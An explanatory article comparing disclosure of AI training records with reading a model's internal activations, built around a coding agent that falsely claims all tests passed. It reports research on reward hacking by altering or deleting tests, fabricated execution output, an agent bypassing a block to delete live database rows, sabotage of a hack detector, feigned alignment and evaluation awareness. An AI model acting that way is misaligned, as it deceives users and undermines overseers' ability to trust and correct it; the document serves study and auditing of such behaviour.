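# Disclosing how an AI model was trained and what happens inside it when it runs

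## Two kinds of information about an AI model

Large language models are computer programs that produce text piece by piece, and products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on them. The companies that develop the most capable models keep much of the detail about them private, so researchers, regulators, auditors and customers who want to check a model depend on what its developer discloses. A developer can disclose *training information*, which is information about how it made the model, such as the data it used, the design and training methods it chose, and the model's test results during development. It can also disclose the model's *internal state*, which is the set of values the model computes between receiving a particular request and answering it.

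Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a language model with tools for editing files and running commands) to fix a bug and then run the project's tests. The agent replies that it has fixed the bug and all the tests passed. The programmer runs the tests herself, and two fail. She wants to know why the agent said they had all passed and whether it will make claims like that again. Records of the model's training and the numbers computed inside it during that session can help answer different parts of these questions.

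### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a numerical strength, or *weight*, which is set by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In *pretraining*, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, and often images and sound, through the network. A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make each error smaller. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Claude Opus 5's training text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens, according to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026).

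Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but does not make it a dependable assistant. The developer then refines it in *post-training*, partly by further training on chosen examples (*fine-tuning*) and partly by *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, as in mathematics and programming.

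*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual check for programming tasks. The developer takes a real bug report and its repair from a public software project, restores the code to the version before the repair, and gives the model the bug report. When the model has finished, software runs hidden tests on the resulting code. The tests fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one, so passing them is treated as a correct repair and rewarded. The model can also earn the reward by deleting or altering tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or ending the program early with a success signal. Training reinforces these behaviours just as it reinforces real repairs, and researchers call the result *reward hacking*.

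After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A request reaches the model as a string of tokens. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through its layers. The numbers each layer produces are called *activations*. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer (invented but realistic figures) would produce 640,000 activations for every token. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, which is intermediate working, before the final answer. The computer usually discards the activations when the session ends.

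### The distinction in symbols, and a test for it

Let D stand for the training data and M for the method: the network's design, the training algorithm, the reward rules, the amount of computing power. Let s stand for chance, such as the random numbers at which the weights start. Training T turns these into weights θ:

θ = T(D, M, s)

Running the model on an input x gives internal states h, and from these comes an output y:

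h = f(θ, x), then h → y

The input x is everything the model is given to work from at that moment. For the coding agent, that means its instructions, the programmer's request, the contents of the files it opened, the results of its commands and the text it has written so far. Training information describes D, M and T, while internal-state information describes h.

Anyone who has the weights and the complete text of a session can compute f again and recover the activations, apart from small rounding differences, even months later. But nobody can run T backwards to recover a full record of training, because the weights don't list the documents and rewards used, and different mixtures of data, method and luck can produce models that behave alike. If a developer loses or withholds its training records, access to the model will not replace them.

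Most facts about a model can be sorted by asking whether they would be the same whatever input the model received. For example, if hidden tests supplied the reward for an agent's coding tasks, that is true of the agent in every session, so it is training information. A pattern in the activations as the agent wrote "passed" is specific to that session, because a different request would have produced different activations.

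**Weights.** The weights don't change between requests, so they count as fixed information. Training produces them, but they contain no record of how it was done. Someone can have every number in θ and not know whether the reward rule checked the agent's reports for accuracy. The weights are also needed to compute h. It is therefore clearest to treat them as a separate item that links the two kinds of information.

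A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one point in training. A series of checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared, so the series is training information. But running a checkpoint with weights θ′ on an input x also produces internal states, f(θ′, x). Those states are facts about θ′, and the released model may differ. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document published with the model to describe its training, tests and safeguards, reports readings of the model's activations and notes that they came from an earlier "snapshot", Anthropic's word for a checkpoint.

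The **system prompt** is a standing instruction that a company places before every conversation. It may be identical for millions of users, so it looks like a fixed fact about the model. But it is part of the input x, so rewriting it changes the activations and not the weights. The system prompt is therefore a fact about deployment, rather than training information or internal state.

**Results of tests before release** count as training information because they arise during development and nothing a user types later can change them. Each result summarizes many runs. For example, Anthropic scored Opus 5 for "false completion claims", meaning claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not, which is the same fault the coding agent showed. Another model judged about 3,200 simulated sessions. The score describes a tendency across scenarios that Anthropic chose, so it does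 not show what happened in the programmer's session. Anthropic says such scores are useful mainly for comparing one model with another.

A model's chain of thought varies with the request, so it is information about a particular run. It consists of output text rather than activations. The model writes it token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups it with ordinary outputs, as something evaluators sometimes receive without access to the model's internals. It may or may not describe the model's computation faithfully.

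**Stored logs.** A log of the agent's session is a record of one run, even though it never changes once the company has saved it. The test applies to what the log records, which would have been different if the programmer had asked for something else.

The two kinds of information overlap most in reinforcement learning, because training there consists of running the model. Each attempt has its own x, h and y, and its score is then used to update θ. The transcript of an attempt is therefore both a run record of the checkpoint that made it and training information about the final model. Anthropic counts the prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning as part of its training corpus. Run records can also become training data after release, when a developer fine-tunes a model on customers' conversations and so adds those logs to D. The *International AI Safety Report* describes such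 updates as common practice, which means that one product name can cover several sets of weights within a year. A disclosure of either kind is hard to use unless the developer says which set it concerns.

### Access to the model and access to its history

What an outsider can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives. The usual terms for levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which took the first three from software testing and added two. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities of candidate tokens or some of the activations. *White-box* access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients (measures of how a result would shift if one number changed slightly),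 and the freedom to fine-tune it. *De facto white-box* access lets the auditor run any white-box analysis through an interface without being able to copy the weights. *Outside-the-box* access covers everything around the model, including documents, source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues also tabulated which techniques each type of access permits. In condensed form:

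| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks that use token probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks that use gradients; study of the model's internal mechanisms; fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |
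| Examining training data, methods and source code; planning tests around the developer's own results | no | no | no | no | yes |

The columns from black-box to white-box are ordered by increasing access, and each permits everything the previous one does. Outside-the-box access is separate and doesn't overlap with the other four. Someone who downloads an "open-weight" model from a company that has published nothing about its data has full white-box access but almost no outside-the-box access, so they cannot inspect the training data. An auditor could also have the developer's entire archive without being able to query the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the two as "model access" and "model information", though the levels of access they propose for evaluators increase both together.

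These categories do not exactly match training information and internal state. White-box access covers both θ and h. Outside-the-box access is broader than training information because it includes the system prompt and other facts about deployment. The table also understates what grey-box access allows. The definition includes activations, but the table lists only methods that use token probabilities, which Casper and colleagues chose as a common example of the many forms of grey-box access.

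One of their examples shows what each dimension offers. An auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Questioning the chatbot can reveal instances of pandering, but finding none doesn't establish how it would answer other questions. An auditor with access to the activations can train a *probe*, a small classifier that looks for a property in those numbers, to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the probe fails, that is stronger evidence against this sort of pandering, because the model seems to lack the information it would need. The evidence is not conclusive, since a poor probe can fail even when the information is there. If documents show that the developer trained the model on judgements from an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor knows which biases to look for first.

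Casper and colleagues point out that a summary sheet on a model is far less useful than comprehensive records of training and testing. In its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. In the notation above, this statement reveals that both D and M changed, but not how. Someone investigating a false report about tests would first want the new grading rule. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that a few developers are highly open about how they build their systems, but that policymakers and the public know little about how most advanced models are built. It grants that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information.

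### What the evidence could settle about the coding agent

Take the reward records first, meaning the scoring rule together with the training attempts and their scores. From these an investigator could establish:

- whether the score depended on the agent's final message at all. Under the scheme that *Coding or Cheating?* describes, software scores the code, so a false "all tests passed" would cost the model nothing and gain it nothing;
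- whether a grader that did read the message, human or machine, gave credit for claims without checking them;
- how often false reports of this kind turned up in training, and what they scored.

Anthropic used an automated tool to summarise about 1.5 million attempts from the final phase of Opus 5's training. In some, the model fabricated execution output for work it had not done. In others, it edited or deleted tests in order to pass. The system card lists these behaviours without counts or scores. The scores matter because a fabrication should be interpreted differently depending on whether training rewarded or penalised it. Anthropic does report that one other attempt, in which the model fixed a bug when the user had only asked for an explanation, earned no reward.

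Even complete records would establish only a general tendency, and the investigator has to explain a single incident. The activations from the session could help show whether the model, when it produced the word "passed", internally represented the tests as having failed, succeeded, or never run. The output would be the same in each case. Anthropic's work suggests that activations can reveal such differences. Using a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions in words, Anthropic found cases in which Opus 5 produced invented facts while its activations represented them as fabrications. In another case, the model got around a block and deleted rows from a live database. The descriptions indicated that it had represented the user as having approved the deletion, although the transcript contains no approval. A model may therefore make a false statement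 while internally representing it as false, or because it has represented the facts incorrectly, and the two problems would probably need different remedies.

These readings came largely from an early checkpoint and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, so they do not show how common either pattern is in ordinary use. A tool produced the readings by translating numbers into English, and its translations can be wrong.

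Several of the programmer's questions lie beyond both kinds of evidence:

- *Did the tests fail?* She has to run them, or read the log of the agent's commands.
- *Did the failure message reach the model?* A coding agent is a model plus other software, and that software may have cut off a long test report before the failures appeared. The log of the model's inputs would show this.
- *How often does the agent mislead other customers?* That takes outputs from many sessions in actual use.
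- *Would a different reward have prevented it?* Records can make the reward a plausible cause. To confirm it, the developer would have to train again with a changed method, T(D, M′, s), and compare the two models, ideally over several values of s.

The log is the easiest evidence on the list to obtain and the right place to begin, though it is neither training information nor internal state. If it shows that the agent never issued the command to run the tests, the investigator can rule out half of the possible explanations before asking the developer for anything confidential.

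### Who wants which kind

Safety researchers want to know what produced a behaviour and whether it will recur in untested situations. They can use both kinds of information, and they also need the weights to run the model on new inputs. Auditors have a narrower aim, which is to check whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. Casper and colleagues argue that outside-the-box information helps auditors design tests, gives them clues about likely faults and lets them trace a fault to someone's decision.

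*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 400 people: 250 users of generative AI, 94 who build products with it and 56 who work in or advise on AI policy. All three groups rated all 13 forms of transparency in the survey as important. Policymakers gave significantly higher ratings than the others to information about training data, reports on social and ethical impact, and independent audits. They want to know whether a company built its system responsibly and who can hold it to account, and information about training helps answer that. Ordinary users cared most about whether an answer is accurate and what happens to their personal data. Builders' priorities depended on the task. When the survey asked them to choose between models for a product, as a business customer would, the share who picked at least one item about governance, such as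 audits or training data, rose from 56% to 77%.

None of the 13 items concerned activations. The closest was an indication of how confident the system is in an answer, which a developer might derive from the model's internal values. This item had one of the widest gaps between importance and availability in every group (55 points on a 100-point scale for users, about 30 for the other two). Such an indication could have helped the programmer with two failing tests. Training data and system prompts also had some of the widest gaps in all three groups. The policy figures come from only 56 people, whom the researchers recruited mostly through personal networks. "Availability" in this survey means what respondents believed was available, and 112 of the 400 could not say whether the AI tool they had in mind came with any information about its training data.

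## What training records contain and what they reveal

Outsiders usually get training information from one of three kinds of document. A *datasheet* describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed the format as a list of questions for the dataset's creators: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses they advise against. A *model card* describes a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) called for a short statement of the model's intended uses and its training and test data, with results broken down by group so that a good average could not hide poor performance for some people. A *system card*, such as the one for Claude Opus 5, covers a whole product and can run to hundreds of pages.

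Developers write these documents themselves, from records they mostly keep private: data inventories, configuration files, the code that computes rewards, saved checkpoints and test logs. Researchers learned much of what they know about the value of such records by training their own models, changing one part of the training, and comparing the results.

### Data sources and filters

A data record lists where the training text came from, how much came from each source, and what the developer removed. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask companies for their five largest sources in each of several categories: public datasets, data from the company's own users, licensed material, newly commissioned human work, and *synthetic* data, which a model generated.

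The simplest inference from such a list is that a model probably knows little about a subject its developer removed from the data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, the researchers first removed text bearing on biological weapons. A blocklist of technical terms flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier decided which of those to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times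 as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

A detailed filtering record is therefore good evidence about the weights and what someone who downloads them could do, but weaker evidence about a product. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing information when it was put in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look up and use what the filter had removed. Their models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of the missing material from related science.

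Training data affects how models behave as well as what they know. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained models of the same size and varied the amount of text about AI systems in each one's training data. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. This suggests that a breakdown of a corpus by subject would be useful even for subjects that nobody considers hazardous.

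In both experiments, someone reading the data could see why it mattered. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reports a case in which reading the data would not help. The researchers instructed a model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that fine-tuning had made misaligned, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Almost 10% of the new student's answers to open questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

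The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which points to the cause. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Write J for the table of how much each output shifts when each weight shifts. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training the student to imitate those outputs moves its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own change is

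Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This is a square, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. The proof covers one small step, but the owl experiment suggests that something similar happens over full fine-tuning.

An auditor who read every line of the student's dataset would have found only lists of numbers. The auditor would have learned more from knowing which model wrote them, what instructions it was given, and how it had been trained. A list of synthetic data sources that names the generating models is more useful here than access to the text, but an auditor still couldn't identify the trait from it unless someone had also tested the teacher.

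### Architecture and compute

An architecture record gives the number of layers and weights, the kinds of input the model accepts, and how many of the weights are active for each token. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training took. A common rule of thumb for pretraining connects the two:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Anyone who knows two of three quantities (the number of training tokens, the number of training operations and the number of active weights) can estimate the third. For instance, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens with 10²⁶ operations would have about 1.7 trillion active weights. This helps explain why companies guard all three.

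Without disclosure, outside estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had greatly overestimated the compute used because algorithms had improved faster than spending on compute.

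Compute shows the scale of a training run and, with chip prices, roughly what it cost. It has become a less useful guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training methods differ in how much capability they yield per operation, with reasoning training as its main example. Two models trained with the same total compute could therefore differ widely in capability if one developer used more of it for reinforcement learning. A record that splits compute by training stage would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not show whether a model that can do dangerous work is inclined to do it.

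### Rewards and training environments

For reinforcement learning, the record consists of the tasks, the tools the model had, the scoring code or the instructions to a grader (including whether the grader saw the chain of thought), and ideally the model's attempts with their scores. A researcher can use the scoring code to look for loopholes and predict which forms of reward hacking would have scored well. It is harder to predict what else a model learns when it finds a loophole.

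In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by further training on documents that described them or through the prompt. One trick altered the testing software so that every test would register as passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When asked to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers asked it a simple question about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

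Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks. Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting worked better. The wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

This last result limits what anyone can conclude from a reward rule alone. The scoring code and the cheating were the same in both versions, and only about a line of the prompt differed. A reviewer who received the code without the training prompts could not have told the two models apart. The experiment also started from planted knowledge and hand-picked tasks, so it shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial models.

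Public records rarely go into this much detail. None of the 100 criteria that Wan and colleagues use requires developers to disclose reward rules. The closest criterion is whether the developer clearly describes the learning objective of each training stage, which a company could presumably meet without releasing any scoring code.

### Checkpoints

Saved checkpoints show the order of events during training. In the Anthropic experiment, scores on the misalignment tests rose sharply at the point when the model learned to cheat. Researchers with only the final model would have seen both behaviours but not which came first.

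*Pythia* (2023), by Biderman and colleagues, was for some years the largest public resource of this kind. It released 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, all trained on public data in a known order. Researchers can test successive checkpoints until a behaviour appears, then look up what the model had just processed. For most of training, however, the checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so even a sudden change can only be traced to a span of that size. The timing may also be a coincidence, because the behaviour may depend on text from much earlier. To test whether the suspected data caused the behaviour, researchers have to retrain from the earlier checkpoint with that data removed.

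Reproducing a training run takes the original data and code as well as the weights, and few developers release all three. One exception is OPEN-1B, a fully reproducible training run. Wan and colleagues' criteria include openly releasing a finished model's weights, but not its intermediate checkpoints.

### Internal test results

Companies publish test results more readily than any other part of the training record. The value of those results depends on details that companies usually keep private, above all whether the test questions were in the training data. If 300 of a test's 1,000 questions were in the training data, a model that answers all of those correctly and half of the rest scores 65%, though its score on the unfamiliar questions is only 50%. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses this overlap, and that companies often describe their testing methods in too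 little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests.

Anthropic's system cards report an automated misalignment score, on which lower is better. IT之家 lists 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, in rising order of pretraining scale. This trend could mean that larger models behave better. Kaplan cautions that they have also become better at recognising an evaluation, so part of the improvement may exist only under test. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but evidence from inside the model might.

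### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, measures how much of this material companies make public. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which others build products. Companies earn one point for each of 100 yes-or-no criteria they meet. In the 2025 edition, 34 criteria concern the resources behind the model, such as data, labour, compute and code, 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. The researchers ask each company for a report on its most important model, score it, and let the company respond. Six of the 13 companies in 2025 sent no report, so the researchers collected public information on them by hand, with help from an AI agent.

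| Group in 2025 | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest result in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM met six criteria that no other company met. Scores this far apart suggest that disclosure is largely a matter of choice, and Wan and colleagues interpret them the same way. The companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the models' effect on the economy. Six of them, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for information about the model itself, including its size and architecture. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba offer their models for download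 but average only 30.

The average over all companies was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Wan and colleagues describe this as a reversal of earlier progress. The comparison needs care, because in 2025 they rewrote the criteria for the first time and made several of them stricter. They also scored four companies that were new to the Index: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop. (The 2024 average has its own oddities, since five of that year's 14 companies were absent in 2025.)

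Some of the decline is nevertheless real. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, while IBM's and Writer's rose under the same stricter criteria. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

A company earns a point on the Index by disclosing something. The researchers check whether a disclosure is specific enough to count, but they cannot audit a training run. None of the criteria covers activations, so even a perfect score would leave the model's internal state unexamined. Some laws now require companies to publish a summary of their training data, which may raise scores in the areas where they are lowest.

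### A worked case: OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published how well each of the company's models since GPT-3.5 predicted text after pretraining, a measurement that companies almost never share. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but judged that the need for shared safety measures was more important.

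The measurement is *log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. To obtain it, researchers run the model over text that they kept out of its training. At each of the n tokens, they note the probability p that the model had given to the token that actually comes next. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A perfect predictor would score 0. Reversing the logarithm turns a score L into an average probability, e⁻ᴸ. This average is a geometric mean, which low probabilities pull down sharply. For example, the geometric mean of 90% and 10% is 30%.

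OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. That last model was probably GPT-6.2 or an internal model built on the same pretraining, to judge by the labels on OpenAI's chart, as the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, infers. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in machine learning, then

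- GPT-3.5: e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37, an average probability of 37% for the correct next token;
- the 0.76 model: e^(−0.76) ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

The newer system, which solves open problems, gains ten percentage points over GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That gain compounds with each token. Over 100 tokens, the newer model would typically give the actual text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

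The test text comes from OpenAI's codebase, so these percentages apply to code, not to language in general. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most, and warns that code is a poor guide to the abilities of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The figures let outsiders see that the pace had changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the research organisation METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This means that average probability improved by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

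The cause of the change matters a great deal for safety, because one possible cause is AI systems speeding up AI research. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Both accounts fit the curve. To choose between them, an outsider would need to know how much compute each model used and have some record of whether people or AI systems came up with the ideas. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi mentions another possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the bend could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI's set of held-out text is small, and OpenAI changed its models' tokenizer (the software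 that cuts text into tokens) around GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

### Pachocki's proposed limits and the objections

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity, together with other measurements, to set common limits on development. Each developer would commit not to go below a given score until researchers reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between scores of about 0.70 and 0.68, where the average probability passes 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be. The news site PYMNTS notes that he didn't name a first limit or a date.

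He lists four weaknesses in the measure, and outside critics have enlarged on most of them.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company uses its own test text and mixture of training data. Differences between tokenizers add to the difficulty. If one tokenizer splits a file into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200, a model that averages 0.8 per token with the first predicts the file as well as a model that averages 1.0 with the second. Both total 200, but the second model's published score would be a quarter higher. Taylor and McCoy propose a correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file instead of the number of tokens. Microsoft was able to make a direct comparison because its MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI allowed Microsoft to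 run the model on OpenAI's test text. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, but he answers that new abilities keep emerging as it falls. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) gives part of the reason. Loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, while a multiple-choice result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the particular wrong answers, which is harder to predict.

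A lower score doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Suppose a model always gives the correct token a probability of 60%. The correct token is its first choice every time, and it scores 0.51. A more confident model gives the correct token 99% in nine cases out of ten and 40% in the tenth, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. This model makes more mistakes, but its score is much better, at about 0.10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off between confidence and accuracy, and proves that if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong. This matters less for a limit on development, since the models in question do become more capable overall, but it is a reason not to rank models by small differences in score.

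A subtler problem is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. This floor is above 0 because some text is inherently unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's codebase were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the removable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove 13%. Evenly spaced limits might therefore permit very uneven steps in capability.

The objection with the most evidence behind it concerns everything that happens after pretraining. Reasoning in a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do and leaves its perplexity unchanged, as Pachocki grants. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to him with Anthropic's own loss curve and this argument. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. IT之家 gives his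 figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss indicates a model's minimum capability, not its maximum.

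Kaplan also fears that companies would stay under a limit on loss by pretraining less and relying more on reinforcement learning, where a flawed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals nobody intended. The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues gives that fear some support. Kaplan instead proposes combining capability scores taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposes that embedded assessors verify the figures, including those for models outsiders cannot use, and that companies wait for a period before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

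## Reading a model's internal states

Kaplan's caution about Anthropic's misalignment scores concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may not mention this recognition in its output, so researchers look for it in the activations. These are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and researchers need several steps to turn them into a statement about the model.

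### From numbers to a claim

Researchers first run the model on some text and record some of its activations, the intermediate values it computes. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recorded activations at the colon just before each of the model's replies, where the model often stores information about the coming reply.

Researchers also choose which layer to read, and that choice can determine what they find. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored it. A tool fitted to a layer just before the midpoint of the network picked up references to those errors. The same kind of tool fitted two-thirds of the way through picked up only the separate habits that resulted, such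 as favoring chocolate in recipes.

Next come contrasting inputs. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated prompts that described a situation as a test, and matching prompts that described the same situation without saying so. The difference between the average activations of the two sets is a direction, v:

v = mean(h for test prompts) − mean(h for matching prompts)

To use v as a detector, researchers multiply each number in v by the corresponding number in a new list of activations, then add the products. A high total means the new activations resemble those of the test prompts. Any other difference between the two sets of prompts also affects v, so if the test prompts are longer, v partly measures length.

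The detector then has to work on cases unlike the ones used to produce it. Some of Anthropic's prompts contained phrases such as "this is a test", so v might respond to the wording rather than to the model's recognition of a test. Trying the detector on transcripts without such phrases would help distinguish the two. Even a detector that passes may be detecting information that the model computes but never uses. To check this, researchers change the activations along v and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

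### Linear probes

Instead of taking a difference of averages, researchers can let an algorithm fit the detector. The usual form is a linear probe:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's own list of numbers, which has the same length as h, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The algorithm adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on examples that have the property and close to 0 on examples that lack it.

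Suppose someone builds a probe for "the tests failed" and applies it to the coding agent as it writes "passed". With three activations in place of several thousand, and invented values w = (1.5, −2, 0.5) and b = −0.5:

- in the programmer's session h = (2, 0.4, 1), so w·h + b = 3 − 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.2 and p ≈ 0.90;
- in another session h = (0.2, 0.9, 0.6), so w·h + b = 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −1.7 and p ≈ 0.15.

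The first reading suggests that the model represented the tests as having failed while it reported success. A probe takes so little computation that a developer can run it on live traffic.

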